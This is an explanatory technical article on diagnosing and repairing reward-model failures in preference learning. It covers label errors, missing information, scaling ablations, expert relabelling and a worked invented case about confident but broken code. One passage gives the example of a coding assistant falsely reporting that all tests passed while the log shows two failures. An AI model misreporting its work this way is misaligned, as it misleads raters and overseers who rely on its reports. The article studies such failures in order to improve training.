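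Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a learner that assigns a probability to each possible hidden state and updates these probabilities, called its beliefs, as it makes new observations. Its model of how the world works is slightly wrong, so its beliefs are wrong too. The preference labels follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities for the correct beliefs.

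They prove a bound on the error in the learned reward. With a suitable setting of the method, and leaving out logarithmic factors, it has the form

error ≤ c₁/√N + c₂√ε,

where N is the number of comparisons, ε is the average error in the beliefs, and c₁ and c₂ depend on the problem. Collecting 100 times as many comparisons cuts the first term to a tenth but leaves the second unchanged. Cutting the belief error to a quarter halves the second term.

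The bound is an upper limit, so it does not prove that the actual error stops falling. Zolnouri and Cayci also ran a simulation with 20 hidden states, between 10 and 50,000 comparisons, and belief errors that they set directly. More comparisons reduced the median error, while larger belief errors generally increased it. The theory assumes a reward that is linear in known features, so it shows how missing information can limit a reward model, but not how large the effect would be in a language model.

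Raters can also lack information. Suppose a coding assistant reports that all tests passed, and the rater sees this report but not the log showing that two tests failed. The rater will probably prefer the false report to an honest one. The label is wrong because it differs from what the developers want, but asking the rater to be more careful would not correct it. As in the Skywork-Reward-V2 relabelling experiment, the rater needs a way to check the facts.

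To test for missing information, developers should first list what information the raters and the reward model each had. They can then give the model the raters' extra information and retrain it on the same labels, or give the raters the model's extra information and have them judge the same pairs again. If the model clearly improves, or the raters change many labels, that suggests missing information. This problem differs from the lack of knowledge discussed earlier because a larger model may have learned more chemistry in pretraining, but pretraining can't supply the contents of a file that one user attached to a message.

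### How the usual tests would misread these failures

| Actual cause | Learning curve | Scaling ablation | Relabelling by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several rules fit the data | Held-out error is low, so nothing seems wrong | Larger models do not reliably give better policies, so the labels seem wrong | Experts confirm the labels, so the model seems too limited |
| The responses have changed | Error is low on old pairs, so nothing seems wrong | A larger model may cope better with new responses, so size seems to be the whole problem | Experts confirm the old labels, so the model seems too limited |
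| People want different things | Error levels off high, which looks like random label error or limited capacity | Size helps little, so the labels seem wrong | Experts reject many labels, so the labels seem wrong |
| The reward model lacks information | Error levels off high, which looks like random label error or limited capacity | Size helps little, so the labels seem wrong | Experts confirm the labels, so the model seems too limited |
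| The raters lack information | Held-out error is low, so nothing seems wrong | A larger model fits the labels better, so it seems to be an improvement | Experts with the same information confirm the labels, so the model seems too limited |

The learning curve is most misleading when held-out error keeps falling. In the scratching task, increasing the data from 780 to 52,326 pairs raised test accuracy from 86.9% to 92.8%, but the policy's success rate rose only from 0% to 1.3%.

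Relabelling is most misleading when people have different preferences. Experts who like short answers will reject labels that favour long ones, and a developer who sees only their verdicts will conclude that the original raters were careless. A second panel with other tastes would reject different labels, so developers who suspect differing preferences should compare two panels' verdicts before correcting any labels.

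In two rows of the table, larger models do not help in the scaling ablation, which suggests the labels are wrong, but experts confirm the labels, which suggests the model is too limited. A developer who considers only those two causes might keep switching between buying larger models and paying for new labels. In these cases, it makes more sense to check what the training pairs leave undetermined and what information is missing from the reward model's input.

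## In what order should the tests be run, and which fix follows from each answer?

Running the cheap tests first saves money, but some tests also depend on the results of others. The test labels need checking before anything else, because a learning curve measured against wrong labels can be misleading no matter how much data is used. Retraining comes last because it is expensive and developers need the earlier results to decide which labels and models to compare.

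| Step | Main cost | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check a sample of test labels | A few hundred expert judgements | A decision about the target preference |
| 2. Look at training error and repeat the run with new seeds | A few training runs | Only the existing data and model |
| 3. Look for changed responses, missing coverage and missing information | A few hundred new labels | A reliable way to label new pairs |
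| 4. Run a learning curve and a scaling ablation | Many training runs | A checked test set that includes the failure |
| 5. Score the training examples | Computing time on one trained model | Trusted validation pairs and a suspected bias |
| 6. Relabel training pairs, with a control sample | Thousands of expert judgements | Experts who can judge better than the raters |
| 7. Retrain with one factor changed at a time | Several runs for each combination | Corrected training and test labels |

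The order is not strict. A team with little computing power could reasonably score the training examples earlier, since this can take less computation than a learning curve. The result is harder to act on, though, because some pairs always rank as the most harmful.

Reading some pairs by hand takes little effort and can catch mechanical faults. *Aligning to Illusions* mentions a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset that people found only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release. The corrected ratings favoured a different response in nearly half of the examples.

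### An invented case: confident but wrong code

In this invented example, developers train a reward model with 8 billion parameters on 40,000 pairs of answers to programming questions. The model often prefers a broken program with a confident explanation to a working program whose explanation admits some doubt. The model may be unable to tell whether code works, or confident explanations may have misled the raters.

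Real data makes the second explanation plausible. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that HH-RLHF responses expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question won about 14 percentage points less often, after adjusting for length. Min and colleagues also give examples from that dataset of raters preferring verbose or misleading answers to accurate ones.

The developers first ask experts to run the code in 300 random test pairs, and the experts reject 6% of the labels. They then use automated tests to find 1,000 more test pairs in which the confident program fails and the hesitant one works. The original labels are wrong on 45% of these pairs, and the reward model picks the working program in 60% and matches the original label in 70%. The developers also collect 1,000 pairs in which the confident program works, to check whether a repair merely teaches the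 model to prefer hesitation.

Next, they look at training error. The model matches the recorded labels on 74% of the training pairs of the failing kind, which could mean that the model is limited or that the labels are partly random. Even a much better fit would not have shown that the labels were correct. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Llama, trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, fitted corrupted answers to maths problems nearly as fast as correct ones. Accuracy on the failing kind ranges from 58% to 62% across five seeds, so the failure is not specific to one run.

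The developers then sample fresh responses from the current language model. The reward model does about as badly on these, so a change in the responses does not explain the failure. The training set contains 2,000 pairs in which the confident program fails and the hesitant one works, so the data can in principle separate confidence from correctness.

Movva and colleagues have a method for checking coverage when nobody knows which features matter. They represent each pair by the difference between its two responses' vectors, and train a sparse autoencoder (a network that describes each input with a few features from a learned list) on these differences. A language model then describes each feature in words. If paired responses never differ in some respect, the labels contain no information about preferences on it.

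When the developers compare what the raters and the model saw, they find that the raters could not run the code. That may have caused some of the failure, but the developers still need to know how much.

On the failing kind of pair, accuracy is 59%, 60% and 60% with 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 training pairs, while agreement with the original test labels rises from 66% to 70%. Buying more labels of the same kind would therefore be a poor use of money. A reward model with 70 billion parameters reaches 64% accuracy, so size seems to matter only a little.

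The developers next compute influence scores, using 100 other checked pairs for validation. Experts reject 58% of the 200 labels with the most harmful scores, and most of those labels favour the confident program. The experts then relabel all 2,000 training pairs of the suspected kind, whichever response the model prefers, and 2,000 other pairs chosen at random as a control. They overturn 45% of the labels in the first group and 4% in the second.

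### Changing the model and the labels separately

The developers now train four kinds of reward model, each with five seeds. The table gives their average accuracy on the 1,000 test pairs in which the confident program fails:

| | Original labels | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 60% | 72% |
| 70 billion parameters | 64% | 86% |

Expert labels add 12 points for the small model and 22 for the large one, an average of 17. Switching to the large model adds 4 points with the original labels and 14 with the expert labels, an average of 9. The interaction is the difference between the two label effects, 22 − 12 = 10 points. Expert labels help the large model more, perhaps because it can more often predict from the code whether a program works.

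The original labels and the small model's limits both contributed to the failure. The developers should correct the labels even if they keep the small model, and a larger model helps much more after the correction than before. If they had stopped at the scaling ablation, they would have seen a gain of only 4 points and probably decided against the larger model.

Two controls support this reading. A small model trained with corrections to the 2,000 other pairs, chosen at random, scores 61%, so expert correction alone does not explain the gain. All four kinds of model also still score near 90% on the pairs in which the confident program works, so they have not just learned to prefer hesitation.

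Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of up to about 1.5 points. If the four errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of about 2.8 points, twice that of either average effect.

In a variant of the case, the larger model makes things worse until the labels improve:

| | Original labels | Expert labels |
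|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 60% | 72% |
| 70 billion parameters | 52% | 86% |

In this example, the larger model scores 8 points lower than the smaller one when both are trained on the original labels, and 14 points higher when both are trained on the expert labels. The average gain of 3 points is misleading in both cases. Suppose the larger model also raises agreement with the original test labels from 70% to 85%. A developer who trusted those test labels would choose the larger model and make the reward model worse. Using the checked test labels without correcting the training data would lead the developer to reject the larger model, which performs best once the training labels are corrected.

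A real experiment in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* has the same layout, with the training method in place of the label source. Researchers flipped labels in the training set of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, left the test labels alone and measured mean squared error:

| Qwen2.5 model | Ordinary training | Noise-robust training |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.087 | 0.066 |
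| 72 billion parameters | 0.078 | 0.056 |

The robust method lowers the error by 0.021 for the small model and 0.022 for the large one. Using the larger model lowers it by 0.009 without the robust method and 0.010 with it. Each repair therefore lowers the error by about the same amount whether or not developers also make the other.

### What each result allows a developer to conclude

| Result | Conclusion | Repair or next step |
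|---|---|---|
| Experts reject test labels that the model had disagreed with | Some apparent failures are errors in the test | Correct the test set and measure again |
| The failure appears only with some seeds | The data do not firmly determine the rule | Add pairs that separate the competing rules |
| Accuracy drops on fresh responses, but the same kind of model can learn them from new labels | The responses have changed | Label fresh responses and retrain |
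| Error on checked labels still falls with more data | There is estimation error | Collect more varied pairs |
| The learning curve is flat, but a larger model does better on checked labels | A capacity limit contributes | Use a stronger base model or add reasoning |
| Agreement with the original labels rises while accuracy on checked labels falls | The model is learning systematic label errors | Relabel the affected kind of pair |
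| Expert labels reduce the failure at the same model size | The original labels helped to cause it | Change the raters' instructions or tools, and relabel |
| Expert labels help only the larger model | The smaller model cannot use the corrections | Correct the labels and use the larger model |
| Neither expert labels nor a larger model helps | Neither change addresses the cause | Look again at coverage, missing information and the form of the model |

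### Repairs for random label errors

If label errors are random, more judgements help, but developers have to choose between labelling new pairs and relabelling existing ones. Suppose raters err on 20% of pairs and the developers can collect 30,000 judgements. 30,000 pairs with one label each are worth about 10,800 clean pairs, by the formula for random flips given earlier. With three labels on each of 10,000 pairs, the majority is wrong just 10.4% of the time, but the pairs are worth only about 6,300 clean ones. New pairs are therefore better for training, unless prompts and responses are scarce. Repeated labels are more useful in the test set, where errors distort the score directly.

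Developers can also change the loss. Let L be the usual loss for the recorded label, L′ the loss for the opposite label, and ε the share of labels that raters flip. Label smoothing minimises (1 − ε)L + εL′, which is lowest when the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 1 − ε. With ε = 10%, training stops widening the score difference at about 2.2.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a second version, robust DPO, which removes the bias that flips introduce:

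corrected loss = [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

For a score difference of 1.5, L is 0.20 and L′ is 1.70. With ε = 20%, the corrected loss is −0.30 if the recorded label is right and 2.20 if it is flipped. The average is 0.8 × (−0.30) + 0.2 × 2.20 = 0.20, the same as the loss on a clean label. At ε = 50%, the labels contain no information and the denominator is zero. The guide recommends setting ε between 5% and 20%, which may be too low for datasets whose annotators agree only 60–70% of the time.

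A third approach needs no estimate of the flip rate ε. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) treats reward modelling as two-class classification, which allows a symmetric loss to replace the usual, non-symmetric Bradley-Terry loss. A loss is symmetric if its values for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant. With such a loss, random label flips multiply the average loss by 1 − 2ε and add a constant, so the best model stays the same.

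These corrections all assume that every pair has the same chance of a flip. *When Human Preferences Flip* replaces ε with a probability that depends on the example. The optimal-transport method, SelectiveRM, does not estimate flip probabilities at all. It works with ratings of single responses, and repeats these steps during training:

1. Represent each prompt and response as a vector, using a language model that stays fixed.
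2. Compute a cost for matching each labelled example with each of the reward model's predictions. The cost is high if the texts differ or if the label differs from the prediction.
3. Find the cheapest way to match a chosen fraction κ of the examples. Labels that contradict the predictions for similar texts are expensive to match, so they tend to be left out.
4. Update the reward model on the matched examples only.

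The best κ is roughly the share of labels that are correct, so developers still need to estimate the noise. In tests with deliberately flipped labels, the method lowered the error on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.089 to 0.057, compared with 0.062 for the best of 15 alternatives. On UltraFeedback, it lowered the error only from 0.120 to 0.107. The researchers acknowledge that the method may fail if wrong labels follow a consistent pattern, as they would if all the raters trusted confident explanations.

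Some methods revise labels instead of ignoring them. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) trains a reward model to score individual steps of reasoning, changes the labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions, and then trains the model again. An earlier filter had already removed many errors, so a strong conflict was more likely to mean a bad label than a bad prediction. Developers who are still diagnosing a failure cannot assume that the label is more likely to be wrong.

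### Repairs for systematic label errors

The right fix depends on why the raters went wrong. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* recommends quality control when raters are careless, clearer policies when the existing ones are ambiguous, and deliberation when raters have different values. In the hypothetical case, the raters need a way to run the code.

Asking raters to justify their choices is a weak form of quality control. In *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the researchers secretly presented the rejected response as the chosen one, and participants failed to notice 91% of the time. Some praised details that appeared only in the response they had rejected.

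Relabelling a small, well-chosen group of pairs can have a large effect. Movva and colleagues found that responses that refused a request won 31 percentage points less often in Chatbot Arena data, even though many of the requests were harmful. They reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs that showed this preference most strongly, then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while changes on the other parts stayed within the margin of error.

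A model that merely couldn't judge safety would score near 25% on that test, the rate expected from guessing, so a score of 8.9% suggests that the model had learned to prefer the wrong answers. But the researchers decided which answers counted as correct. The voters may have wanted what they voted for, and the reversal corrects an error only if the developers want such requests refused.

*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) examines part of HH-RLHF and attributes much of its unreliability to pairs in which both responses are harmful or contain misinformation. Relabelling cannot fix these pairs, which need a better response or an option to reject both.

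### Labels that lose the strength of a preference

A label can be correct and still omit useful information. If raters can only choose a winner, a slight preference and a strong one produce the same label. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, replace it with a number Z between 0 and 1, and minimise

−Z log σ(Δ) − (1 − Z) log σ(−Δ),

where Δ is the first response's score minus the second's. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response, so that the label has a definite value.

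To test this, they used a large reward model to assign a probability to each pair, and drew labels with two, three or five levels from it. These are the resulting accuracies on RewardBench, averaged over five runs:

| Training labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
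| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain comes from adding a tie option. Five-level labels improved accuracy by less than half a point on held-out pairs from the training source, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the benefit. The two-level labels were random draws, which probably made them noisier than a careful rater's choices.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, if labels are right on average, finer ordinal labels leave the average loss over unlimited data unchanged, so the best model is the same. Finer labels reduce random variation in a finite sample, which can reduce estimation error, but they do not correct a shared bias.

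In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, the model learns the boundaries between levels from the data. A Llama model trained this way on HelpSteer2 made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for a standard Bradley-Terry model. The average score difference on its errors was also smaller, at 0.50 compared with 3.83, but this overstates the improvement. Reward scores have no fixed unit, and the method penalises large boundary values, which also tends to keep scores small. The advantage depends on the base model. With Zephyr-7B, a simpler method that fixes the probabilities for each level averaged 80.7%, compared with 76.8% for learned boundaries.

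### Repairs for limited models and limited data

For a capacity limit, developers can use a stronger base model or let the reward model reason before it scores, as in the experiments described earlier. For estimation error, the fix is to collect more pairs, preferably with new prompts and new kinds of response.

If labels are expensive, synthetic pairs are an alternative. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, create them without writing any text. Their method, LENS, trains a small network, a variational autoencoder, to compress and restore the vector that a language model computes for each response. Adding a little random noise to a compressed vector before restoring it produces the vector of an imaginary, similar response. LENS then pairs variants of chosen responses with variants of rejected ones.

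Tao and colleagues enlarged a dataset of 1,000 HH-RLHF pairs eightfold. The reward model chose the best of 16 responses to each prompt, and a gold reward model scored its choices. The average score rose from 1.43 to 2.20. Enlarging the dataset with generated text and retraining a whole language model raised the score from 1.49 to 1.93 and took 5.2 hours, compared with 0.4 hours for the first method.

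The synthetic pairs inherit the original labels, so LENS also multiplies any label errors. Tao and colleagues prove that a new pair keeps most of the original score difference if the added noise and the restoration error are small, so nearly equal responses may switch order. The new pairs also resemble the old ones. If a dataset has no examples of confident but broken code, LENS will probably not add any.

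### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Using a larger model to overcome systematic label errors can backfire, as Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found for image classification in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). They used an automated checker to flag suspicious test labels in ten datasets, then had five people review each flagged item selected for checking. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. On the mislabelled images, larger models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often.

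The larger models were still better overall on the corrected test sets because wrong labels were rare. But on ImageNet, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 if the prevalence of mislabelled images increased by 6%. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by contrast, larger models copied the errors less, so developers have to measure the effect on their own data.

The opposite mistake is to treat every pair that the model gets wrong as a bad label and delete it. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranked preference pairs by their loss under models that had not trained on them. Removing the hardest pairs improved language models trained with DPO, but reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. Most of those labels were therefore probably not backwards. Some may still have been, because reversing them all would also have spoiled the correct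 ones and could have hidden any benefit.

The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. A filter tuned for the smaller model would discard 36% of the pairs, nearly half of which the larger model could have used. Developers who later tried the larger model on the filtered data might underestimate the value of its extra capacity.

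In the invented case, deleting the 2,000 disputed pairs would remove all the wrong labels that favoured confident, broken programs, but also every training pair in which a hesitant program works and a confident one fails. The reward model could then keep rewarding confidence, and relabelling the remaining pairs would not show why.
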